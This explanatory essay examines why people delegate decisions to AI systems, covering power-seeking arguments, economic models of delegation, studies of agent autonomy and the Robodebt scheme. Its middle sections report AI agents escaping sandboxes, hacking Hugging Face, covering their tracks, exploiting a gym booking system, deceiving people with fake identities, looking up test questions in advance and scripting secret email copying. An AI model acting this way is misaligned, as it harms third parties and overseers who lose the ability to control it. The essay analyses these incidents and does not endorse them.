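His long list of what power-seeking might look like in more capable systems includes taking access directly, as when a system breaks out of a closed environment, hacks other machines or copies itself. It also includes working through people, whom a system might mislead, impersonate or persuade to act for it. Persuasion is awkward for the delegation argument because a human still makes a decision. If a system tricks an engineer into issuing it a login, then a person provided the access, as the second premise requires, and formally authorised it. But we don't normally treat a signature obtained by fraud as a free choice, and we should treat access obtained by a system's lies the same way.

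In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) points out that people would not necessarily be worse off if AI systems gained power. He distinguishes *power-to*, the capacity to do many things, from *power-over*, the ability to get someone to do what they otherwise wouldn't. If one party has illegitimate power over another, the other has lost power by definition. But two parties can gain power-to together, as when a researcher who cures cancer gains it through her new wealth and her patients gain it through better health. Instrumental convergence concerns power-to. For people to be worse off, the systems would also have to take resources that people need, use their power in ways that make the world harder to live in, or find it worthwhile to control people, perhaps for their labour or to stop them switching the systems off.

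Bales sees several reasons why AI systems might not try to control people by force. People would retaliate with the help of their own AI systems, so trade might be an easier way to get human labour. A weak system couldn't dominate anyone, and a very strong one might gain little from human work and face little threat from human resistance. A system's goals also matter. A trading system that only has to advise on one trade within the next minute has no use for control of civilisation, but one built to make as much money as possible, by any method and with no time limit, might. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require AI systems to gain extreme amounts of power, a possibility that remains speculative. He guesses that they won't seek power insatiably.

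Carlsmith has since acknowledged that the classic argument depends heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over easily and by many routes. If a takeover might well fail, a system has to weigh the consequences of failure against what it could get by cooperating, and whether it should attempt a takeover is much less obvious.

The philosophers Carlsmith and Bales both accept that AI systems first get power from people. Carlsmith expects people to deploy risky agents because the agents are useful and behave well in tests. Bales takes the possibility of AI seizing power seriously partly because people will already have given the systems a great deal of it. Unlike Bryson and LeCun, both philosophers doubt that people who have given a capable system some power can count on limiting it to that amount.

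### What AI agents did without permission in 2026

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counts three major incidents by early September 2026 in which agents got out of their sandboxes, and rejects "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism. In the best-documented incident, in July, OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations on more than 1,000 research agents, which it was supposed to have isolated from one another. The agents had permission to work on the test problems, but they left their sandboxes, exchanged messages on hidden boards and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data.

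About 700 agents took part directly in the attack on Hugging Face, and no human had ordered it, according to enikos.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη αρχίζει να ξεφεύγει από τον ανθρώπινο έλεγχο*, a Greek summary of a New York Times analysis. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who investigated, said the model knew it should not attack Hugging Face and understood it was breaking the rules. At one point the agents looked for ways to cover their tracks. OpenAI called the models' actions "unintended" and a by-product of their attempts to solve the evaluations, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

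Several human choices made this possible. OpenAI chose to run many agents with hacking skills and chose the containment that failed, and its monitoring did not catch the escape in time. But Hugging Face made none of these choices, and it had not connected OpenAI's agents to its internal systems or agreed to serve as a target. The agents took their access to those systems, so the premise that people provide an AI system's access is false for Hugging Face's computers, although it is true for OpenAI's.

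LeCun, by contrast, thinks the agents did what their designers had built them to do and that OpenAI had failed to isolate them properly, according to El Destape's *Está delirando*. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, goes further. Quoted in The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*, she criticises people who attribute "recklessness" to the agent instead of the organisation that designed, deployed and failed to contain it. She argues that software has no purposes apart from the specifications, incentives and testing its developers chose. People who say the model "wanted" to attack will look to technical research for the remedy and accept such incidents as part of progress, while those who focus on the company will ask for compulsory testing, incident reports, liability for foreseeable harm and conditions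 on release.

Dignum was answering a post by Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, who thinks the agents' behaviour is itself the problem. Bengio called the attack a "wake-up call" and pointed out that controlled tests had shown for months that agents would cheat and deceive to reach goals nobody intended.

Dignum is right about who should answer for the attack, but her account and LeCun's are less convincing as explanations of it. Weak security explains how the agents were able to attack, but not why they did. Although a better sandbox would have kept them away from Hugging Face, OpenAI would have needed one much less if its agents had stayed within their task when they found a way out. Training could connect the two explanations, since a developer that rewards a model for solving tests may also be teaching it to solve them by any method that works. In that case, training prepared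 the agents for what they did, even though nobody at OpenAI wanted it.

In early August, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubted that the agents that had escaped at OpenAI and Anthropic knew they were cheating. Egan (2026), in *Godfather of AI*, quotes him as saying that they were only trying to complete their goals. Greenblatt's account deserves more weight for the Hugging Face attack because he had investigated it. The rule did not hold the agents back, and that matters more in practice than whether "knew" is a suitable word for software.

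The sandbox explanation does not apply to a smaller incident in Australia, which involved no sandbox. A man asked his AI agent, which ran on software called OpenClaw and used Anthropic's Claude as its model, to help him move up the waiting list for a gym class. The Indian Express reports that the agent exploited weaknesses in the gym's booking software, made reservations weeks before bookings opened and removed a person who was ahead of him on the list. The man had given the agent a goal and a way to reach the booking system, but had not authorised it to get him a place by any means.

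The details come from the man's own account, and the harm was slight. But the case shows the difference between access and permission more clearly than the OpenAI one, because the agent was supposed to be online and dealing with the gym, so no containment had to fail. The man left the method to the agent, other people had built an agent that could find software flaws, and the gym used software that had them. These were all ordinary decisions, and none was a decision to take another customer's place.

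AI systems have also used persuasion. In August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that Anthropic's most advanced model had used fake identities to deceive real people and had tried to plant malicious code. Egan reports that it did so unprompted. To deceive people outside the test, the model must have had some channel to them, which whoever set up the test had either opened or failed to close. The model crossed a line when it used that channel to lie. If one of those people had believed the fake identity and accepted the code, that person would have granted the model access, but it would be absurd to call that delegation.

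Several companies had these failures. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in July that their models had escaped a sandbox and hacked into other systems, and Meta reported in August that one of its agents had hacked into another organisation. Building better sandboxes is sound advice, but it doesn't guarantee much when three of the best-resourced developers in the world have failed to isolate their agents within a few months of each other.

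### Can people take the power back?

People did regain control in these cases, which counts in favour of the delegation argument, but OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents were doing. The agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face reported the breach on 16 July. OpenAI first detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, six days after the break-in had ended, and identified its models as the source on 21 July. Before 19 July, OpenAI had the authority to stop the agents but lacked the information it needed to do so.

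Another set of OpenAI agents went unnoticed for longer. Their tasks included looking up demographic and economic data, and from May onwards they used an abandoned German-language programming wiki. They began to look there for ways to see test questions before receiving them. The public learned of this from an independent team months later. Sydney Von Arx, a researcher who described the case, thinks there may be others like it.

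Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes the July incident more starkly than OpenAI does. In November he told the Hindustan Times Leadership Summit that the agents had come back from Hugging Face and taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. He added that similar events could easily happen in financial markets. A United Nations scientific panel on AI defines loss of control as the inability of humans to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. By that standard, OpenAI lost control for some days and then regained it.

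Carlsmith calls this kind of recovery "correction", and its difficulty varies widely. A laboratory that notices a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut it down. A system that has copied itself to an unknown number of computers around the world would be much harder to remove. How far a system gets depends on its opponents' strength as well as its own ability, and its opponents will have AI systems too. To grow, it would need money, a lot of computing power and a way to hide activities that are difficult to hide. The chip shortage that constrains Anthropic would also constrain an escaped model, which would have to steal or rent hardware that others are already competing for. For now, these obstacles make it unlikely that an AI system will seize power and keep it, though AI systems have already seized access for short periods.

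The 2026 incidents closely resemble what Carlsmith called warning shots four years earlier. He expected comparatively weak systems to lie, break out of closed environments and take resources without permission while people could still correct them. Such warnings are valuable, but he gives several reasons not to rely on them. Developers may suppress the behaviour without removing its cause. For example, a system punished for lying may learn to avoid only the lies that get detected. More capable systems will also be better at predicting what their overseers will catch, so a fall in incidents could mean that systems are safer or that they are better at avoiding detection. Even when everyone has seen the warnings, some companies may deploy anyway for profit or competitive advantage, which puts pressure on the cautious ones. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, which governments have still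 not solved even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

An incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November shows how hard it can be to fix the cause, because training meant to prevent unauthorised actions may have led an agent to plan one. After its context (the text it had been working from) was reset, the agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran them, and no email was sent. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model will read.

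Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, expects AI systems to become harder to correct as they improve. He told reporters in August that people won't be able to keep control of them simply by outthinking them, though he also stressed how uncertain the future is. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who appeared on a panel with him, objected to "doomerism" and described AI as a powerful tool that does harm if people don't use it the right way. Her description fits the retailer's capped payment tool well, but it fits the agents that attacked Hugging Face less well because no one was using them against Hugging Face.

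Tighter permissions and better monitoring would probably have stopped most of the 2026 incidents, so LeCun and Bryson are right that people have more control than they have been using. But the people who could have used it were at OpenAI and Anthropic, or were gym members in Australia. Hugging Face could strengthen its defences and the gym could fix its booking software, but neither could withdraw an agent's internet access. The customer who lost a place on the gym's waiting list may never have known that an AI system was involved.

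## Why do people and organisations hand decisions to AI systems?

The gym member in Australia told his agent what he wanted and left it to find a way. People often delegate to avoid working out the steps themselves, and they save little effort or time if they have to specify or check each one. Park lists four jobs that managers give AI systems: sorting incoming cases so that the important ones reach them, suggesting options they would otherwise have to search for, condensing long documents, and testing a plan against objections. Each of these saves attention, which managers are usually short of, so a system can be worth using even when it makes mistakes.

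But whoever decides on someone else's behalf may not choose what that person would have chosen. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1980s, using a model simple enough to work through by hand.

### What a better-informed agent is worth

Bengt Holmström published the standard model of delegation in 1984, and *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) sets out its assumptions. In a refund version of the model, a customer returns a damaged item, and the right refund is some share of the price between 0 and 1. The retailer doesn't know the right share and considers every value equally likely. The agent knows it from examining the photographs, but prefers to pay slightly more, by an amount *b* that economists call the agent's bias. The retailer's loss is the square of the gap between the share paid and the right one, so doubling the error quadruples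 the loss.

If the retailer decides without the agent's information, its best choice is to refund half the price every time. Its average loss is then 1/12, or about 0.083. If it delegates, the agent overpays by *b* on every claim, and the loss is *b*². Delegating is better when *b*² is below 1/12, or when *b* is below about 0.29. If the agent overpays by a tenth of the price, the loss is 0.01, roughly an eighth of the loss from always refunding half.

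Holmström found that the retailer can do better than either by letting the agent give any refund up to a cap. An agent that would refund 110 per cent of the price of a worthless item is certainly overpaying, and a cap prevents this. With these assumptions, the best cap is 1 − *b*, which reduces the average loss to *b*² − 4*b*³/3.

| Bias | Loss from guessing | Loss from full delegation | Loss with the best cap |
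|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 (cap at 0.9) |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 (cap at 0.8) |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 (cap at 0.7) |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 (cap at 0.5) |

At a bias of 0.3, full delegation is worse than guessing, but capped delegation is still clearly better than guessing. This advantage disappears only at a bias of 0.5, where the cap is so low that the agent refunds half the price on every claim, as the retailer would have done alone.

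The retailer could also ask the agent for advice and keep the decision. However, Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that a principal is better off handing over control unless the conflict of interest is large compared with her own uncertainty. If she only asks for advice, she will discount it because she knows the adviser exaggerates, and the adviser will exaggerate further because he expects the discount. With a bias of 0.1, the agent can credibly tell the retailer only whether the right share is above or below 0.3. The retailer then pays 0.65 or 0.15, and its average loss is 0.031, about three times what it would lose by letting the agent decide. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

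These results assume an adviser who changes their advice when they expect it to be discounted, as an ambitious employee might. If a refund model added a tenth to every claim, the retailer could ask for its advice and take that tenth off. A known, constant bias is therefore less of a problem in software than in a person.

Aghion and Tirole add the principal's own efforts to gather information. Suppose the best project would be worth 100 to her and the agent's favourite would be worth 80 on average. She works out the best project for herself one time in five, and the agent identifies his favourite nine times in ten. She can expect 77.6 if she keeps the right to overrule him and 74 if she gives it up. An employee might make up the difference by working harder once nobody could overrule him, since raising his success rate from 90 to just over 96 per cent would be enough. An AI model would not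 work harder for that reason, so the principal's main reason to give up the right to overrule it is to save the time she would spend investigating its proposals.

### What changes when nobody knows the bias

A retailer that rents a model cannot look up the model's bias. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, point out that the classic models assume the principal knows the bias, which is unrealistic for AI. If the bias *b* varies from claim to claim, the loss from full delegation is the average of *b*², which equals the square of the average bias plus its variance. Two systems with the same average bias can therefore produce very different losses.

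Suppose a refund model is right on nineteen claims out of twenty and overpays by twice the item's price on the twentieth. Its average bias is 0.1, the same as that of a model that always overpays by a tenth of the price. But the retailer's average loss per claim is 0.2 with the erratic model, compared with 0.01 for the consistent one, and more than twice the loss from guessing. A retailer that tried the erratic model on a dozen claims would have a better than even chance of seeing no mistakes. Capping refunds at the full price of the item would reduce the loss from 0.2 to about 0.017, even if nobody knew about the fault.

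Herrmann and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a game. Alice can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8, each with equal probability, or leave it closed and get nothing. If she decides for herself, she should always open it, and she gets 2 on average. She can also let Bob decide, and he first learns one value that the box doesn't hold. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, her average would rise to 2.33. But Bob values whatever is in the box either 4 more or 3 less than she does, and she can't tell which. He therefore opens the box too readily or too cautiously, and her average falls to 1.92. Bob's information would raise Alice's average by 0.33, but his unpredictable preferences lower it by 0.42, so she should decide for herself.

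Herrmann and colleagues also prove that a person should be willing to delegate *every* decision to a system only if learning exactly what it believed and valued would lead her to adopt its preferences. This is a very demanding condition, and delegating one kind of decision requires much less. A retailer can reasonably let a model settle refunds even if it wouldn't trust that model to choose its next chief executive.

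Deciding whether to delegate to an AI system is harder when the system can do things its principal can't, because this greater reach means it faces different decisions. For example, a system asked to book a gym class might find a flaw in the booking software. A friend doing the same task would probably not have found the flaw, and so would never have had to decide whether to exploit it. Greater reach can favour delegation if it brings better opportunities, or count against it if it brings worse temptations. The principal therefore can't judge the system only by how well it handles the decisions she used to make herself.

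He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, look for rules that limit the principal's worst-case loss when she has no idea which circumstances are likely. If the agent's bias is known and the rule is fixed, she should let the agent choose freely when the bias is at most 0.5 and not delegate at all when it is larger. She can do better with a rule that is partly random. For a bias of 0.5, the best such rule always allows a default refund of about 41 per cent, never allows anything between that and 59 per cent, and sometimes allows a range of higher refunds, with limits that she draws by lot. The gap stops the agent from adding a little to every refund. To exceed the default it must make a large jump, which it prefers to do only when the case is strong. The lottery ensures that no single kind of claim exposes the principal to the agent's whole bias. Together, the gap and the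 lottery cut the worst-case loss from 0.25 to about 0.17.

He and colleagues show that the same rule remains the best guarantee when the bias is unknown, as long as the principal knows the largest possible bias and designs the rule for it. For a refund model, the payment tool limits the damage even if the retailer can't quantify the bias. It is hard to see what maximum anyone could have set for the OpenAI agents before they attacked Hugging Face.

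### Why the remaining human steps come under pressure

Once an organisation has delegated most of a job, it has a growing incentive to delegate the rest. Amdahl's law, which computer engineers have used since the 1960s, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster:

*speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)*

Here *p* is the share of the original time taken by the part that was sped up, and *s* is how many times faster that part has become. Suppose a job takes people 100 hours, and an AI system does 90 hours' worth of it 50 times faster. That part now takes 1.8 hours, and people still need 10 hours for the rest, so the whole job takes 11.8 hours and runs about 8.5 times faster. The part left to people now takes up 85 per cent of the total time, compared with 10 per cent before.

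A manager who wants to go faster still will gain little from a better model, because the job would take ten hours even if the AI's part took no time. But if she also hands over nine of the ten hours that people still work, so that the AI system does 99 per cent of the work, the job takes just under three hours and is about 34 times faster than it was originally. People often spend the hours they keep on checking and approving, and these hours now look like the main cause of delay.

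The incentive is much weaker when AI does only a small part of a job. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives an example from hardware design in which generating a design takes a fifth of the total time. Making this step 20 times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of only 1.235, and even an infinitely fast generator could not raise this above 1.25. Real work also differs from this calculation because some steps run in parallel. If a design won't be reviewed until Thursday, producing it on Monday instead of Wednesday doesn't finish the process any sooner.

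The formula treats the human part as fixed, but organisations can rearrange their work around it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a ceiling on research output when computing is unlimited but people must still do some tasks. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks and no task can make up for another, output cannot exceed ten times what the human staff would produce alone, the same ceiling as Amdahl's. If extra work on some tasks can partly make up for less work on others, the ceiling is higher, reaching a hundred times at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 (economists' measure of how easily one input replaces another). An organisation that finds such substitutes can make large gains while people keep their remaining tasks.

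A firm can also use the speed of AI to do more work instead of finishing sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that the human part of a job is mostly judgement about what is new in it, and that adding more AI agents doesn't speed this up. The firm could instead use the agents to take on more routine problems in the same time. Slow experiments can also be a bottleneck. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that in AI research it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model. Removing the need for a person's approval wouldn't make that experiment finish sooner.

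Amdahl's law measures only time, so it doesn't account for the errors that people catch. The manager with the 100-hour job could finish it in 50 hours, twice as fast as before, and give people 48 hours for the part that used to take them ten. The time AI saves would then allow nearly five times as much human attention. Whether she does this depends partly on how fast her competitors work.

### When competition forces the decision

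A commentary in NDTV Profit argues that market forces will make it hard to slow down, because a firm that refuses to automate may lose to one that does. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, present a version of this argument as a game between firms that can replace staff with AI. In their model, workers who lose their jobs spend less, which reduces sales for every firm in the sector. A firm that automates keeps all the wage savings but bears only part of the lost sales.

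In a simplified example, two firms of equal size can each save $7 million by automating. Each firm that automates reduces customer spending by $10 million, and the two firms share that loss equally. The table gives the change in profits, in millions of dollars, compared with neither firm automating.

| | Firm B keeps its staff | Firm B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps its staff** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −5, B: +2 |
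| **Firm A automates** | A: +2, B: −5 | A: −3, B: −3 |

If firm B keeps its staff, firm A gains 2 by automating. If firm B automates, firm A loses 3 by automating and 5 by keeping its staff. Automating is therefore firm A's best choice whatever firm B does, and the same is true for firm B. Both automate and each loses 3, although both would be better off if neither had. Even if both firms foresee this outcome, neither has a reason to act differently.

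The dilemma arises only when the saving is between $5 million and $10 million. Below $5 million, a firm's own share of the lost sales outweighs what it saves, so neither automates. Above $10 million, both firms are better off even when both automate, though their workers may be worse off. The dilemma also depends on how quickly people find new jobs, since workers who soon earn as much as before don't cut their spending.

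More competitors make the problem worse. With ten firms instead of two, each bears only $1 million of the $10 million in lost sales, so it will automate if doing so saves more than $1 million. A monopolist would bear the full $10 million, so it would automate only if the saving exceeded that amount.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate their results with an AI system that costs 30 per cent of a worker's wage, workers who spend half their income in the sector, and displaced workers who recover 30 per cent of their lost pay. For every $100 in wages it replaces, a firm saves $70 and the sector loses $35 in sales. In the simple two-firm game, both firms gain from automating, so there is no dilemma. But if each further task is harder to automate than the last, many competing firms would automate twice as much as would maximise their joint profits. The model therefore gives more support to the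 claim that competition pushes automation too far than to the claim that it makes every firm poorer.

A firm has less reason to be careful about handing over decisions when it keeps the benefit and other people bear much of the harm. If a retailer stops checking refunds and its model pays fraudsters, the retailer loses the money, so it has a good reason to keep checking. But if a developer gives its agents more freedom to finish research sooner and they break into another company's computers, the developer gets the faster research and the other company has to deal with the break-in.

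Promises between firms don't solve the problem in this model, because each firm would still gain by breaking its word. A $5 million tax on each firm that automates, equal to what its decision costs the other firm, would turn the $2 million gain from automating alone into a $3 million loss, and both firms would keep their staff. But the firms in this model choose only once. Firms that compete for years and can see what their rivals are doing have more reason to hold back, since a rival can respond the next year.

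### What people do when they can delegate

People sometimes delegate too little or too much. Psychologists have found evidence of both *algorithm aversion*, in which people avoid relying on an algorithm, often after seeing it make a mistake, and *algorithm appreciation*, in which they give its advice more weight than a person's. Control seems to matter a good deal. Stefano Puntoni, a professor of marketing at Wharton, told The Indian Express that control is "the other side of the delegation coin". Research cited in a guide he co-wrote suggests that people are most willing to adopt agents with a moderate amount of autonomy, because an agent with too little seems useless and one with too much makes them feel they have lost their freedom to choose.

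*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested what people ask machines to do when they can earn money by cheating. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and, for each roll, earned as many cents as the number reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they had seen. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program in one of three ways.

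| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by deniability. Writing "if the die shows 2, report 6" is plainly telling the program to lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can let the program misreport the roll and avoid thinking of herself as a cheat. Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, describes this as "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions".

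The 15 per cent figure needs some care, because only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest. A person who set the dial at random would have counted as honest about 14 per cent of the time. But many participants clearly weren't choosing at random, since the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that between a third and a half of the dishonest participants in this group cheated as much as possible. The main results also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest. Deniability doesn't explain why honesty fell to 75 per cent among people who had to write out each lie, a drop the researchers had not expected. They also asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern, so the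 experiments are stronger evidence that behaviour changed than of why it changed.

A second study, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half of them delegated whichever method of instruction they had, although the researchers had expected more to do so when the instructions could be vague. This counts against the idea that people seek out machines to escape blame. It seems more likely that they delegate for other reasons and then cheat more when the method makes it easy.

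Later studies used language models, which people could instruct in ordinary English. In the die-roll task, people were not significantly more likely to ask a machine to cheat than to ask another person. In a second task, participants had to declare earnings and pay a 35 per cent tax on them to the Red Cross. They asked for slightly more cheating from machines, wanting them to declare 83 per cent of the income on average, compared with 85 per cent for human agents.

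The agents differed much more. When the instructions called for complete dishonesty, human agents complied 42 per cent of the time in the die-roll task and GPT-4 complied 93 per cent of the time. In the tax task the figures were 26 and 61 per cent. The human agents could earn a bonus for following instructions, so many of them gave up money by refusing. Among the models that Köbis and colleagues tested, the newer ones were harder to restrain than GPT-4, though the far more capable models that OpenAI has since replaced it with may behave differently. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions was the most reliable remedy. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was much less effective.

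In the economic model, a principal prefers an agent whose aims are close to her own. A principal who wants to cheat should therefore prefer a compliant machine to an honest employee, whose aims differ from hers. Köbis and colleagues found some evidence of this in a further study, where people chose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls. They favoured dishonest agents, both human and machine, and were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person.

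Even so, after trying the task themselves and delegating it to both people and machines, 74 per cent of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future, as did most of those who had cheated. Köbis and colleagues suggest making not delegating the default, so that people have to choose to delegate. Much of the software industry is moving in the other direction. Puntoni expects people to delegate more and more tasks as companies build new automation into products they already use, as Microsoft has done with Office. Someone who starts to delegate because of a software update may never have weighed the agent's information against its bias.

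## Which decisions have been handed over so far, and by whom?

The companies that sell AI agents have the best records of what people delegate, because every request passes through their systems. Perplexity and Anthropic have published figures. Other firms and governments disclose much less about what their systems are allowed to decide, and sometimes this comes out only through a court case or a public inquiry.

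### What users ask an agent to do

Perplexity, an AI search company, released a web browser called Comet in July 2025, with a built-in agent that can send emails, book flights and make purchases for the user. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of millions of interactions with the browser from 9 July to 22 October 2025. It counted a request as "agentic" only when the agent took control of the browser or acted on an outside application, which excludes ordinary searches. Five of the paper's six authors worked at Perplexity.

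People mostly used the agent for routine tasks. In a random sample of 100,000 users, productivity tasks such as editing documents and managing accounts made up 36 per cent of requests, learning and research 21 per cent, media 16 per cent and shopping 10 per cent. Help with course exercises was the most common single task, at 9 per cent. Just over half of requests were for personal use.

Few of these requests gave the agent a large decision. Searching for products and filtering the results accounted for 6 per cent of requests, and buying something was not among the five most common tasks. But an agent that filters two hundred pairs of headphones down to three has made most of the choice before the user pays, which is the kind of real authority Aghion and Tirole described. The list of tasks also includes buying and selling shares, sending messages and completing job applications, where mistakes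 are harder to undo.

People who got Comet on its first day made nine times as many agentic requests as those who joined when it opened to everyone in October. That may partly be because they had it for twelve more weeks. The Indian Express cautions that early adopters may be keener on technology than most people. The data can't show which tasks users refused to hand over, or why they were comfortable handing over the others.

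How much a user delegates depends on the product as well as the request. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, gives Perplexity's Comet its highest rating for autonomy. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent stops for approval before sensitive operations, whereas Comet carries on once the user has started it. A user who gives both agents the same task therefore delegates more to Comet, perhaps without knowing it, because the two companies made different design choices. The websites an agent visits may have had no choice about dealing with it. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent when it visited Amazon's store.

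### How approval habits change with experience

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, originally asked the user's permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40 per cent.

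Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. People with about ten sessions interrupted it in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 per cent. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's instruction and its next halt. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but the interruption rate can't establish it. A user who reviews every action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she turns the prompts off, interrupting becomes her main way to stop the agent, and she might do it more often even if she pays less attention overall. Experienced users still let about 91 per cent of turns run without stepping in. The comparison may also be skewed because people who distrust an agent are likely to stop using it early.

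On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it. These questions are a useful safeguard when the model detects its own uncertainty, but they also give it influence over which decisions reach the user. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

Most grants were brief, with a median turn of about 45 seconds, and only the longest turns grew much. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, so greater capability probably doesn't explain all of it. Users may have been learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. From August to December 2025, Anthropic's own staff reduced their interventions from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest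 tasks doubled.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls that customers' software made through its programming interface. Each call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command. About 80 per cent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73 per cent seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions looked irreversible, but that is still about 8,000, including emails sent to customers. These figures are rough because Claude did the rating and Anthropic could not see whether a trade that an agent ordered took place.

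People were also less involved in harder tasks. They took some part in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67 per cent on the most complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual subscribers and small teams. In this mode, software screens the agent's actions and the user sees far fewer permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that users had been approving 97 per cent of these prompts, many of them probably by reflex, although they rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude put to them. Reviewing each action used to be the default, and users in these groups must now turn auto mode off to do it.

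### What firms have delegated

Anthropic's tool-call data give some idea of the work that companies hand to agents. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field, including finance, sales and customer service, accounted for more than a few per cent. This suggests that in early 2026 companies let agents change code more than they let them do any other kind of work. Companies can usually test code changes before using them and undo them afterwards.

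Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) simulated a beer supply chain in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* and found only a weak link between the AI agents' autonomy and costs. Greater autonomy helped businesses near the start of the chain and harmed those nearer the customer. A simulation can't settle what real firms should do, but this one gives little support to the idea that more autonomy is always better.

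Walmart has given a software agent some say over spending in its negotiations with suppliers. It has too many small suppliers for its buyers to negotiate with each one, and had often given them standard terms instead. It now uses software from Pactum to negotiate with many of them. In the first trial, in Canada, the software reached agreement with 64 per cent of the 89 suppliers it approached, according to a 2022 *Harvard Business Review* article co-written by Walmart managers.

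Walmart chose the suppliers and decided what the software could trade, for example a longer notice period in return for a discount or later payment. The delegation was therefore narrow and deliberate, much like the capped refunds in Holmström's model. Walmart's buyers also gave up little control over these contracts, because they had rarely had time to bargain over them and nobody else had been doing it.

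### Robodebt

Governments gave decisions to software long before language models existed. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia ran a scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The software compared two sets of records and did some division, which required no AI in today's sense.

Australians on benefits report their income every fortnight, and their payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. Employers send the tax office income totals, often for a whole year. When a person's total was higher than the income they had reported, the Department of Human Services could spread the total evenly over the fortnights it covered and recalculate the benefit from the average.

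Suppose a man is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the year and correctly receives a $500 benefit in each. He then finds a job that pays $1,600 a fortnight and stops claiming. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight. He earns $20,800 over the year, an average of $800 a fortnight, which would entitle him to only $150. The calculation therefore produces an overpayment of $350 for each of the 13 fortnights, or a total debt of $4,550. He owes nothing, because he had no earnings in the fortnights when he claimed. Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady earnings, but many people claim benefits because their earnings vary.

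Before Robodebt, staff looked into mismatches themselves and could ask an employer for pay records. The scheme moved that work to recipients, who became the main human check on the software, though they might not know that this was their job. The department wrote to them and asked them to confirm or correct the figures online, sometimes for jobs they had held years earlier. If they didn't reply or could no longer find their payslips, the system calculated the debt from the average, often with a 10 per cent recovery fee on top. Some letters went to old addresses. By late 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly the number of cases its staff had previously investigated in a year.

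Cabinet approved the scheme in 2015 on a proposal from Scott Morrison, then minister for social services. It expected the scheme to save more than a billion Australian dollars. Lawyers in Morrison's department had advised that averaging did not fit the law, which required income figures for each fortnight, but the proposal stated that no change in the law was needed. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejected.

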